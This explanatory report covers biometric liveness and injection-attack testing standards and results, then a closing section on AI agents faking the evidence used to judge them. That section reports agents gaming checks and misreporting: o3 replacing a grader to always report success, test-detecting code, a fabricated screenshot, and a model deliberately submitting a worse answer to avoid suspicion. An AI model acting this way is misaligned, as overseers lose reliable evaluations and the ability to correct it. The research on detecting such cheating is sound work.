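| Access to the product | 0 + 0 | 2 + 2 |
| Access to the victim's biometrics | 0 + 0 | 4 + 4 |
| Human supervision | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **47** |

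Scores of 10 to 19 count as basic, 20 to 29 as enhanced basic, 30 to 39 as substantial, and 40 or more as high. At the substantial level, a product fails if attack A works but passes if only attack B does, leaving B as a "residual risk". A buyer who sees only the certificate might not realise that one of the laboratory's attacks succeeded.

Difficulty also changes over time. Suppose someone releases a free program that lets an untrained person carry out attack B in less than a day with ordinary equipment. Time would then score 1 + 3, access to the victim's biometrics would still score 4 + 4, and everything else would fall to zero. The total would be 12, and an unchanged product that had passed at the substantial level would now fail.

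David Yambay of the test laboratory iBeta sees this as an advantage of the method, because the ratings can change as the technology changes. In Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a post that iBeta sponsored, he also explains that any part of the system may stop the attack, so the product doesn't need a dedicated injection detector.

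That is reasonable for judging the whole product, but it makes a pass harder to interpret. Under both drafts, an evaluator who can't inject anything within the allotted time doesn't have to make any fakes, so the product's deepfake detector may never be tested on a deepfake. If someone later finds a way around the virtual-camera check, the bank can tell little from the test result about whether the detector will catch the fakes.

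Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reports that a system from the biometrics company Idemia Public Security blocked every attempt to bypass it. The strength of this evidence depends on the number and variety of attempts. If a laboratory made 30 independent attempts and all failed, the true success rate of such attempts could still be as high as 9.5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Real attackers may also use methods that the laboratory didn't try.

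### The 2026 edition and the international standard

Catalogues also list CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, with the dates 2025 and 2026, which belong to national editions. The Slovenian edition, dated 2025, is explicitly identical to the CEN text of 2024. The Swedish edition, approved in February 2026, is almost certainly an adoption of the 2024 text rather than a revision, because it is labelled edition 1 and has the same scope, exclusions and number of pages as the Slovenian one.

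A revision could come fairly soon. CEN initially limited the specification's validity to three years and planned to ask its members after two years whether it should become a full European Standard. The two years ended in November 2026.

AFNOR proposed the international version, ISO/IEC 25456, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, in October 2024, and the first working draft came out in April 2025. ISO's catalogue still lists it as a working draft whose comment period has closed, so the levels and scores in the first draft may change. The latest target date in the original proposal was July 2027, and iBeta also expects publication in 2027. Biometric Update reported that European experts were still discussing in 2026 a minimum list of injection methods that every test should include.

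Some companies can't wait for the international standard. Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, reports that qualified trust service providers face a deadline at the end of 2026. These companies provide electronic signatures and similar services that have a special legal status in the European Union. Rules from the European standards organisation ETSI cover presentation attacks, injection attacks and the accuracy of face matching. Testing all three is sensible because a product can do well on one and fail on another.

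### How common injection attacks are

Nobody seems to have published a reliable independent count of injection attacks. The most prominent figure, a forecast of more than 4 billion attacks by 2028, comes from a market report by Biometric Update and the research firm Goode Intelligence, and Biometric Update repeats it in its own news coverage. The figure is weak evidence of the need for injection detection because it is a forecast, not a measurement, and comes from a buyers' guide to injection detection.

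ID Tech Wire's *new standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks* notes that many identity-verification vendors have reported a rise in injection attacks. The vendors see the sessions, so they have data that outsiders lack. But they also sell defences against these attacks, and they can count only the attacks their software flags.

Such a count can be far from the truth. Suppose, for example, that a vendor handles a million sessions, of which 100 are injection attacks. Its detector catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the genuine sessions, or about 1,000. The vendor would report roughly 1,080 attacks, more than ten times the real number, and still miss 20 that succeeded. If it had first switched the detector on that year, its figures would also show a large rise in attacks.

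Automation complicates the count further, because one person who submits 10,000 files may appear as 10,000 attacks. That figure accurately measures traffic, but not the number of people attacking banks. Vendors also use different names for the same fraud. Singal (2026) reports in *Beyond ‘deepfake’* that researchers at the identity company Persona and the University at Buffalo have proposed a shared classification for selfie fraud, which could at least make future counts easier to compare.

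The evidence that injection is feasible is stronger than the evidence that it is common. Security agencies in France, Germany and Spain have recognised the threat, and Firc and colleagues got injected deepfakes past a system designed to stop them. A bank has good reason to test for injection, but it can't use the published attack counts to estimate how many of its own applicants are attackers.

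## Standards and public tests of liveness detection

A bank can pay a laboratory to measure how often attacks get past its detector, even if it can't tell how many attackers it faces. Laboratories that test presentation attack detection (PAD) usually follow ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard that defines APCER (the share of attacks of one species that the detector accepts) and BPCER (the share of honest presentations that it rejects). The standard covers how to measure and report these rates but sets no pass mark, so a vendor can truthfully advertise that its detector was tested under it whatever the error rates were.

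### Testing one species at a time

A test of a face system goes roughly as follows.

1. The laboratory decides whether to test the PAD software alone, the capture device with its PAD, or the full system including face matching.
2. It chooses the attack species and makes several fakes of each, copying different people.
3. Testers present each fake repeatedly. They count how often the system accepts it and how often the system doesn't react at all, as when a fingerprint scanner fails to register a fake finger.
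4. Honest volunteers use the system, and the testers count how many it rejects.
5. The laboratory calculates a separate APCER for each species.

Separate rates are necessary because nobody can assemble a representative sample of fakes. A laboratory testing face matching can recruit people who resemble the expected users, and adding more of them shouldn't change the error rates much. But for fake fingers, ISO/IEC point out that age, thickness, moisture, temperature and mixing ratio can all affect the result, so it is easy to define tens of thousands of species from existing materials. A proper statistical test would need hundreds of thousands of presentations, and its error rates still wouldn't apply to the next new material.

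APCER also depends on the tester's skill. Another tester might do better or worse with the same recipe, and practice might raise the rate, so an APCER above zero proves only that the species can succeed. For this reason, ISO/IEC warn that different laboratories won't necessarily get the same results.

### Attack potential and whole-system acceptance

A printed photo that fools a detector is more worrying than a mask that fools it equally often but took an expert several weeks to make. The standard accounts for this difference with attack potential, a measure of the attacker's capability that depends on knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. Laboratories rate injection attacks in a similar way.

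A detector's result at each level of attack potential is the APCER of the most successful species. Suppose an untrained person could carry out three kinds of attack, and a detector accepts 1% of prints, 3% of tablet replays and 12% of photos with the eyes cut out. Its APCER at this level is 12%, rather than the average of about 5%, because an untrained attacker can choose the cut-out photo.

ISO/IEC also consider it valid, at least in a security evaluation, to assume that attackers always use the best possible fakes. The laboratory then rates how much effort and expertise those fakes required. This approach requires fewer test presentations, since there is little point in measuring how often badly made masks fail.

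An impostor has to get past both PAD and the face matcher to enter someone's account. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) measures how often impostors succeed against the full system, again for one species at a time. Suppose a laboratory presents silicone masks 100 times. PAD accepts 20 of these presentations, and the matcher recognises the victim in five of the 20. The APCER is 20% and the IAPAR is 5%.

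The IAPAR is closer to what the bank cares about, but it can make a weak detector look good. In this example, most of the masks that passed PAD were then rejected because they didn't look enough like the victim. A better mask-maker could raise the IAPAR to 20% with no change to the software.

A system can also achieve a low IAPAR by rejecting nearly everyone. The 2023 edition of the standard therefore added a rate that sums the IAPAR and the false reject rate, which is the share of honest users the full system turns away. A system that accepts 1% of attacks and rejects 30% of honest users has a total of 31%, while one that accepts 5% of attacks and rejects 4% of honest users has a total of 9%. The sum gives the two errors equal weight, though a bank may consider one worse than the other.

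In evaluations under Common Criteria, an international framework for testing the security of IT products, a biometric product fails if its impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) exceeds the maximum in its security requirements. Biometric iTC, the technical community that writes the Common Criteria requirements for biometrics, publishes sets of suggested attacks for evaluators. The evaluator calculates the attack potential of each attack, a rating of how hard it is to carry out. The evaluator may change the rating to reflect the expertise the attack actually took, but has to report and justify the change.

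### iBeta's levels and FIDO's certification

"Level 1" and "Level 2" are levels of difficulty that come from iBeta, a US test laboratory, and other laboratories now use the same names. Vendors often advertise that their product passed one of these levels of ISO/IEC 30107-3, but the standard doesn't contain them. Its "levels of evaluation" refer to how much of the system the laboratory tests, from the PAD software to the full system.

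FaceTec, which sells face verification software, describes Level 1 fakes as basic, such as photos and videos, and Level 2 fakes as advanced, such as 3D masks and dolls. It lists three tests that it has passed.

| Date | Laboratory and level | Attacks | Result | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | iBeta, Level 1 | About 1,500, from 6 species | 0% of attacks matched the victim | ZoOm 6.6.0 |
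| February 2019 | iBeta, Level 2 | 1,800, with 6 high-quality fakes | 0% succeeded | ZoOm 6.9.11 |
| June 2023 | BixeLab, Level 2 | 2,100, from Levels 1 and 2 | 0% APCER | Version 9 |

The zero rates don't all measure the same thing. In 2018 iBeta used an earlier version of the IAPAR, which measured how often an attack led to a match, so the matcher may have stopped some fakes that the detector missed. BixeLab's APCER in 2023 covers only the detector's own decisions.

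Level 3 tests use more elaborate fakes, and demand for them has risen sharply, according to Biometric Update's *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking*. BixeLab advises interpreting any such test result only in terms of the particular fakes, test approach and implementation.

The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, runs its own certification programme. Accredited laboratories test the full system, which must stay below a maximum IAPAR for each species and below maximum rates of false matches and false rejections. The certificate therefore covers both security and convenience, which an iBeta level alone does not. FIDO groups attacks into lettered levels by the time, skill and equipment they require. Because its limits are above zero, a certified product may have accepted some fakes during its test.

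### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

Certificates are hard to compare because laboratories make their own fakes and vendors choose their laboratory. Public tests avoid this problem by running the same attacks against many products. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) describes NIST's test of 82 algorithms from 45 developers in early 2023.

NIST ran the software on its own computers, with images that the developers had never seen. The images came from about 20,000 attacks of nine types and 21,000 honest presentations. NIST tested all 82 algorithms on detecting impersonation and 27 of them also on detecting evasion, where a person only wants to avoid recognition. The test covered passive detection in ordinary colour images, but not special sensors, challenges or injected video. If an algorithm failed to process an image, NIST counted the image as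 a detected attack, so developers couldn't improve their BPCER by having the software reject difficult images of honest users.

The table below shows the share of impersonation attacks each algorithm accepted when its threshold was set to reject 1% of honest images. The last column gives the results for one algorithm, from the company ID R&D, on all five types.

| Type of attack | Attack images | Best algorithm for this type | ID R&D's algorithm |
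|---|---|---|---|
| Prints and replays | 1,417 | 0% | 0% |
| Flexible silicone masks | 207 | 0% | 2% |
| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% |
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 1,119 | 7% | 10% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 619 | 13% | 42% |

ID R&D's algorithm shared first place on prints and replays, but two kinds of attack succeed against it 42% of the time. A buyer could not learn this from the prints and replays row alone, or from an average. The plain average of the algorithm's five rates is 19%. Pooling all the attack images gives 29%, because more than half of them are Type 7. If NIST had collected only 500 Type 7 images, the pooled figure for the same software would have been about 15%.

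No algorithm was best against every type of attack. CyberLink's did best on Types 4 and 7 but accepted 18% of Type 1 attacks, the type on which Kakao Brain's did best.

Ngan and colleagues also reported the reverse measure, the share of genuine images rejected (BPCER) when the threshold lets through only 1% of attacks. They suggest this stricter threshold for access to bank accounts, and one set to a fixed BPCER for automatic border gates, where attacks are rare and long queues are a problem. For Type 4 attacks, the best algorithm rejected 20% of genuine images at the stricter threshold.

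Evasion was generally harder to detect, even with the same attack images. For Type 4, the best algorithm accepted 62% of attacks in the evasion test, compared with 13% in the impersonation test. NIST tested Type 5 only as evasion. Kakao Brain's two algorithms accepted 0% and 2% of those attacks, which shows that detecting them was possible in 2023, but the best algorithm from any other company accepted 34%.

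### Cropped images and combined scores

Most of the print and replay images showed the edge of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it. NIST repeated the test with the same 1,417 images cropped to show only the face. The share of attacks accepted rose from 0% to 0.5% for ID R&D's best algorithm and from 0% to 2.8% for Idemia's. An algorithm from Alice Biometrics had also accepted none of the original images, but it dropped out of the top ten on the cropped images, which means it accepted about 6% or more of them.

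This fits the warning from Liu and colleagues about tablet borders. Ngan and colleagues write that errors rose for all algorithms, but their tables contain at least one exception, a Face Direct algorithm whose error rate fell from 47% to 30% in the evasion test. Something at the edges of the uncropped images may have caused some of its errors.

NIST tested a combination of algorithms by adding up the scores of four of the more accurate ones. Each score ranged from −1 (certainly genuine) to +1 (certainly an attack). The sum was more accurate than the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack and most types of evasion, which suggests that the four often made different mistakes. However, NIST chose them knowing that they had done well, and a buyer would have to license all four.

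Video also helped some algorithms, but the evidence is limited. NIST's impersonation test had only 79 attack videos, each with a still image from the same session. One algorithm from the developer STCON accepted 9% of the stills and 3% of the videos, a difference of about five attacks.

### Why NIST kept some species secret

All the attacks in the test were publicly documented, so developers could have prepared for any of them. NIST originally planned not to reveal which ones it had used, because it wanted developers to build detectors that work on unknown attacks instead of tuning them to a list, and because real attackers don't announce their methods. After seeing the results, it named only the types that several developers could already detect well: prints and replays, silicone masks, and ordinary protective face masks.

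The attacks NIST named are thus the ones attackers would gain least from knowing about. Keeping the others secret puts buyers at a disadvantage, because a bank can see that an unknown Type 4 attack defeats most products but can't check whether its own customers are exposed to it. Secrecy also becomes less effective with repeated testing. NIST gave each developer a report card after the test, so a developer who could submit many versions would gradually learn what works on the hidden images. NIST allowed two submissions per developer. Hidden attack types and a limit on submissions would also be useful in tests of AI tamper detectors.

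### The first Homeland Security trial

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests complete products with volunteers and smartphones at the Maryland Test Facility. It presented the liveness results of its first programme, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD), in November 2024. DHS tested six active and 15 passive systems with 661 volunteers, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. It wanted each system to accept fewer than 3% of attacks and reject fewer than 3% of honest users.

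No active system met the target for honest users. The systems rejected between 3.5% and 58.6% of them. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, active systems made errors on 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of people aged 46 and over. NIST had found no obvious pattern by race or sex in its test of passive software, but nobody in that test had to follow instructions on a phone.

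The active systems were better at stopping attacks. DHS counted each system separately on iPhones and Android phones, making 12 combinations. Ten met the target for the simplest attacks, and six met it for the more difficult ones. Two active and two passive systems caught every attack. Prints and screens are the oldest and cheapest attacks on faces. The median error on them was 2%, but one system accepted 88%.

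### The results of March 2026

DHS announced the liveness phase of its next programme, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), in July 2025. Intelligence Community News' *DHS announces phase 3 of RIVR* lists high-resolution photographs, displays and face masks among the attacks. The results came out in March 2026 and use aliases such as P9 instead of vendors' names.

The trial included six active and 12 passive systems. Paravision (2026), the vendor of P9, reports that 645 volunteers took part and that the phones included an iPhone 14, a Galaxy S22 and a Pixel 7. DHS divided the attacks into three classes.

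- Class A: low-effort attacks, such as prints and screen replays.
- Class B: moderate-effort attacks, such as masks and cut-out photos.
- Class C: high-effort attacks that need special hardware or cost more.

Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the 12 passive systems met the minimum standard for honest users, but only P9 met the minimum standard for attacks. According to Paravision, the next-best passive system accepted roughly 14% of attacks, about eight times as many as P9. The vendors' choice of thresholds may be part of the problem. Half of the active systems met the minimum standard for attacks.

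The best-known results are below. The first two systems were the only ones to meet every minimum standard.

| System | Type | Attacks accepted | Honest users rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P9 (Paravision) | Passive | 1.7% | 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |
| A5 (Idemia Public Security) | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| A2 (Identy.io) | Active | 0% | 6% | 18.1 seconds |

Paravision argues that P9's result removes the usual trade-off between security and convenience. The result is impressive, but the comparison with active systems is uneven. DHS gave the passive systems images it had already collected, so P9's 2.3 seconds covers only the software's analysis, while the times for active systems include a person using the phone.

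The trial's "active" label is also misleading. Identy.io's detector requires no gestures or other actions from the user, according to *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026). It was in the active group because the company wanted DHS to test its whole capture process with live users. The trial can't show whether challenges work better than passive analysis if one of the best "active" systems doesn't use them.

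Identy.io's result also shows that an earlier certificate may be a poor guide to how often a system will reject honest users. In iBeta's Level 1 and 2 tests, the company's face biometrics system had accepted no attacks and rejected no honest users. In the DHS trial, which used a large and varied group of real people, it again accepted no attacks but rejected 3.4% of honest users on Android and about 6% on iPhones. DHS's minimum standard allowed at most 5%.

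Aware entered both the active and passive groups. Its passive system, P2, stopped every class C attack but still missed the standard for attacks overall, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*. It must therefore have accepted too many of the simpler attacks. A test that used only the most expensive masks would have missed this weakness. The classes describe the attacker's effort, and attacks that take less effort aren't necessarily easier to detect.

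The pass marks changed between the two programmes, so their pass rates aren't comparable. A5, Idemia's later entry, missed 3.3% of attacks and rejected 4.8% of honest users. It passed, but both rates would have failed the 2024 targets. Idemia's earlier entry had caught every attack in RIVTD, and the public results don't show whether the software, the fakes or the testers account for the difference.

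The aliases let vendors see their results before deciding whether to identify themselves. When Identy.io came forward, only two other liveness vendors had, and Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* suggests that good results had encouraged them to do so. A buyer reading press releases would see the winners and might conclude that liveness detection generally works, even though 11 of 12 passive systems had failed to stop enough attacks.

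In September 2026 DHS extended the programme to test products against deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). Vendors can apply in stages for document validation, selfie matching and attack detection, and DHS plans to share deepfake data. The March results don't indicate how the same products will do on the new tests, because detecting a print held in front of a phone is a different problem from detecting a deepfake.

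### What zero successes in 150 attacks means

Several vendors have reported that none of the attacks on their product succeeded. As with the 30 failed injection attempts, the true success rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation gives the upper limit. If an attack's true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 2% and n = 150, this is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 4.8%. A product that one in 50 attacks can defeat therefore has almost a 5% chance of a perfect result. Setting the formula equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still compatible with no successes at 95% confidence:

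p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attacks, all unsuccessful | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of attacks gives nearly the same answers. At a 2% success rate, an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts has about a 64% chance of getting in at least once.

The number of attacks per species matters more than the total. If iBeta divided its 1,800 attacks on FaceTec's software equally among the six fakes, each failed 300 times but could still have a true success rate as high as 1%. Pooling all 1,800 attacks would lower that limit to 0.17%, but this assumes that all six fakes are equally likely to succeed.

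NIST's report is similarly misleading when it gives its best result on silicone masks as "0 ± 0", which suggests that the error rate is certainly zero. NIST estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the scores it had. If the original sample contains no errors, neither will any new sample, so the estimated range is always zero. With 207 images, the formula above gives an upper limit of 1.4% on the error rate.

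All these limits are optimistic if the attempts resemble one another. Presenting one mask 150 times gives a good estimate for that mask but little information about the next mask from the same workshop. Presenting each of 15 masks ten times would give better evidence with the same number of attempts.

### Why most alarms can be false

The earlier example with printed photos used a poor detector, but rare attacks cause the same problem for a good one. Suppose a bank uses a detector with an APCER of 2% and a BPCER of 1% for 100,000 checks, of which one in 1,000 is an attack.

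| | Number | Alarms | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| Honest users | 99,900 | 999 | 98,901 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,097 | 98,903 |

Attacks cause only 98 of the 1,097 alarms, or about 9%, and honest customers cause the rest. If the same detector ran on a collection like NIST's, with 20,000 attacks and 21,000 honest presentations, attacks would cause about 99% of its alarms. The detector would be equally accurate, but attacks would make up a much larger share of the presentations.

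If the detector caught all 100 attacks, the share of alarms that are real attacks would rise only from 8.9% to 9.1%. Reducing the BPCER from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%, because false alarms would fall from 999 to about 100. Small differences in BPCER matter when attacks are rare, and a test needs many honest users to measure them. If a laboratory tests 300 honest people and the detector rejects none, the detector's true BPCER could still be 1%.

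The detector is still useful, since someone who sets off an alarm is about 90 times as likely to be an attacker as the average applicant. But the bank shouldn't treat an alarm as proof of fraud. It could offer those 1,097 people a different check, such as a video call with an employee, as long as it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first.

### New fakes, persistent attackers and later versions

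A certificate covers only the fakes that the laboratory used. A detector that caught every paper, screen and silicone fake might never have been tested on the nylon masks that Manasa and colleagues bought online. The certificate also excludes attacks outside the scope of PAD, such as injected video and morphs, which are pictures that blend two people's faces so that both can match the same identity document. Laboratories test injected video under separate rules, and ISO/IEC 20059 covers morphs.

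Attackers can also keep working after the test ends. In NIST's evaluation, the images were fixed before the software ran, so no attack could improve in response to a rejection. A laboratory testing a live product can adjust its fakes as it goes, but only within the hours its client has paid for. Someone who owns a copy of the app can practise for months and needs to succeed only once. The 95% limit for 150 failed attacks applies only to attempts like those 150, and an attacker who learns from each failure will make different ones.

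Finally, a test result applies only to the version of the product that was tested. ISO/IEC warn that even slight changes in hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. FaceTec passed iBeta's Level 1 and Level 2 tests less than six months apart, but with different versions of its software. A vendor may update its detector to catch a new deepfake tool and, without noticing, make it worse at recognising prints. A bank running the update would need to repeat the test attacks to know whether the earlier result still holds.

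## How AI agents fake the evidence used to judge them

The attackers in a liveness test are people trying to deceive the camera. An AI agent has no financial motive to falsify its results, and usually nobody tells it to, yet evaluators have caught many agents doing so. The most likely reason is that developers can't directly reward what an agent achieved, so they have to reward it based on sensor readings.

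Suppose a developer trains a coding agent on thousands of tasks like the login repair and rewards it whenever the tests pass. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest attempt at a hard repair passes 10% of the time, while code that rejects only the tested passwords passes 60% of the time. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, so on hard tasks it mostly learns to fake the repair. This can happen without any plan to deceive anyone. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, developers in effect train models to be very aggressive about convincing people that they have solved a problem.

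Instructions can also lead agents to fake evidence. An agent told to "make all the tests pass" can change either the code or the tests, and changing the tests is often less work.

### Tampering, badly written goals and altered rewards

People often use "reward hacking" for any way that a model cheats on a task, but it helps to distinguish measurement tampering, which makes the measurement misleading, from specification gaming, which exploits a badly written goal and can happen even when the measurement is accurate. The best-known example of specification gaming is an AI player in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which circled the same few targets to collect points and never finished the race. Its score was accurate, but its designers had wanted it to win.

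Reward tampering means changing the reward itself, for example by editing the program that calculates it during training. The testing organisation METR points out in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models receive no reward for evaluation results, so the same edit during an evaluation changes only a score. METR treats cheating in evaluations as a sign of what the model learned in training.

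The categories overlap. An agent that edits the grading program during training tampers with both a measurement and its reward. Writing code that rejects only the two tested passwords is partly specification gaming, because the test results are accurate and a better evaluator would have tested more. It is also measurement tampering if the agent wrote the code to make a failed repair look successful.

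### From the robot hand to the grader

An early case of tampering at the scene involved a simulated robot. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues described training robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which looked better. Software learned to predict people's choices and rewarded the robot for behavior it predicted they would prefer. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that on the flat video it seemed to be holding it. The team then added thick lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

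The biometric counterpart is a presentation attack, because the camera worked properly throughout. A printed photo exploits the same lack of depth in a camera's image. The hand's software had found a position that earned approval, and nothing suggests that it had any representation of the people it misled.

Coding agents can fake the behaviour that a test observes by writing programs that act differently when tested. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found models writing code that recognised a particular test, or counted how often the test had called a function, and changed its answer accordingly.

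Other agents tamper with the sensor. METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. In one attempt, o3 returned an object that counted as equal to anything the test compared it with. In another, it switched off a step the timer needed, so the program seemed to finish almost instantly.

Agents can also falsify the record an evaluator sees. One agent presented a fake screenshot of a web app as proof that it had finished the job, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. R&D World reports that OpenAI, in its documentation for GPT-5.6, acknowledges fabricated research results.

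At the decision stage, o3 replaced METR's evaluation program with one that always reported success. An agent can also obtain the correct answers without altering the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In 2025, by contrast, o3 openly described its tricks in its code comments.

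### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to align AI with human intentions, described the general problem through a hypothetical example in its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. An AI system controls a vault full of machinery and has to protect a diamond. The owner watches through a camera and rewards the system if the diamond is still visible at the end. Some sequences of actions keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and leave a screen in front of the camera that shows a diamond. The final video looks the same either way, and the machinery is too complicated for the owner to tell from the actions which will happen.

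The system may have the information that the owner lacks. To choose its actions, it has to predict what the camera will show, and an accurate prediction may depend on whether the diamond is there and whether a screen is in the way. The Center calls this information latent knowledge because it exists inside the system but doesn't appear in the output.

The owner could train the system to answer questions about the diamond, using cases where she knows the truth. But the system would do equally well in this training whether it reported what its own prediction implies about the diamond or gave the answer a person watching the video would give. These answers differ only when the video would fool the person, which are the cases that worry the owner. Roger and colleagues later built a small dataset based on the same story.

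More cameras would help up to a point. A camera at the side of the vault would reveal the screen in front of the first one. But if the owner rewards the system whenever both cameras show a diamond, the system earns as much by fooling both cameras as by protecting the diamond. Adding a third camera to watch the other two would just give the system another camera to fool. George and colleagues' four-channel face detector had a similar weakness, since extra channels did little against fake glasses that fooled most of the channels.

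Tampering with every sensor could be worthwhile for an AI, but the argument doesn't show that it usually would be. Each independent camera makes the fake harder to produce, and with enough cameras, guarding the diamond may be easier. The Center is concerned about future systems that can find plans their owners wouldn't think of, and the added difficulty might be small for them.

### How often agents cheat in tests

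In METR's 2025 tests, o3's cheating rate depended heavily on the task. The model cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, it cheated in about 30% of runs, more than 43 times as often, and on one of those problems METR eventually found cheating in every run. The model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which may have made cheating easier and introduced the idea. The problems were also harder. These rates are probably too low, because METR mainly reviewed runs that had suspiciously high scores or that another model had flagged, and each method missed cases that the other found.

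Asking o3 to use only intended methods clearly didn't stop it from planning to cheat. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several prompts and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces part of the results. o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs (80%) with the original prompt, and in 19 of 20 (95%) when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended. The increase could easily be chance.

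In an ordinary benchmark, it can take an expert to tell a cheat from a clever solution. Zhong and colleagues avoided this difficulty by making tasks that no agent could pass honestly. They had a language model alter the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written description. If the description implied that a function should return 4, a test might check for 5. In the "one-off" version they changed one expected value, and in the "conflicting" version they kept the original test and added a contradictory one. They told the agents to follow the description, so any pass meant the agent had broken the rules. For the larger tasks, they also removed altered tests that the known correct solution or the unchanged code could pass.

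GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, which involve repairing large programs, but only 2.9% of those based on LiveCodeBench, which are short, self-contained problems. The instructions also made a large difference on the conflicting tasks.

| Conflicting tasks | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, two loosest prompts | over 85% | over 85% |
| LiveCodeBench, strictest prompt | 1% | 33% |
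| SWE-bench, strict prompt | 54% | 49% |
| SWE-bench, with an option to stop and ask for a person | 9% | 12% |

The loosest prompt told agents to follow the description and pass all the tests, but doing both was impossible. The strictest prompt told them to stop and explain any flawed test. The contradiction in the loosest prompt can't explain all the cheating, since both models still cheated at rates above 85% without the demand to pass the tests. Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating, but the agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

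These percentages measure how often agents cheat when they cannot pass the tests honestly. They don't estimate how often agents cheat in everyday work, where tests rarely contradict the instructions.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model can complete half the time. The result was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours, over 20 times as long, if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

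In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked on cybersecurity tasks attempted to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI tested five models, and GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. Zhong and colleagues had found that stronger models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Training methods as well as ability seem to affect how often models cheat.

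Percentages from different tests also have different denominators. Secure AI Now reports METR's finding that 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks involved cheating. Suppose an agent attempts such tasks 100 times, succeeding honestly in 21 runs and by cheating in four. Those four runs are 4% of all its runs but 16% of its 25 apparent successes. On harder tasks, with fewer honest successes, the same four runs would be a larger share of apparent successes.

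### What a model has learned about its grader

Reward-seeking is a model's broad tendency to act on what it believes its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which summarises their study for Apollo Research and OpenAI, explains that cheating and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. A model may skip difficult tests out of a narrow habit, without representing a grader at all, and a reward-seeker may behave well as long as it expects a reward for doing so.

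To measure this tendency, they changed what the model believed about the grader and watched whether its behaviour changed too.

1. They had a language model write thousands of fictional memos, articles and papers. One set described an automatic grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost, and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. Another set swapped these preferences.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
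3. They gave both copies the same task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish the task without it.
4. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise.

The documents had to give the grader and the leaders conflicting preferences. If they had described only the grader's preference, the model might have inferred that everyone else shared it.

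Højmark and colleagues used an early and a late version of o3 from a single training run that aimed to improve its abilities.

| Version | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before the extra training, the late version broke its promise about 87% of the time. Training it on documents about a grader that rewards honesty cut that to 9%. An evaluator who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model was honest, even though its honesty depended on what it predicted the grader would reward.

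As a basic check of the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models to please users, graders or OpenAI's leaders. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. A model that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to reward-hack also followed the grader much more than the unmodified model did. On a neutral choice of coding style, the gap rose from 33 to 86 points.

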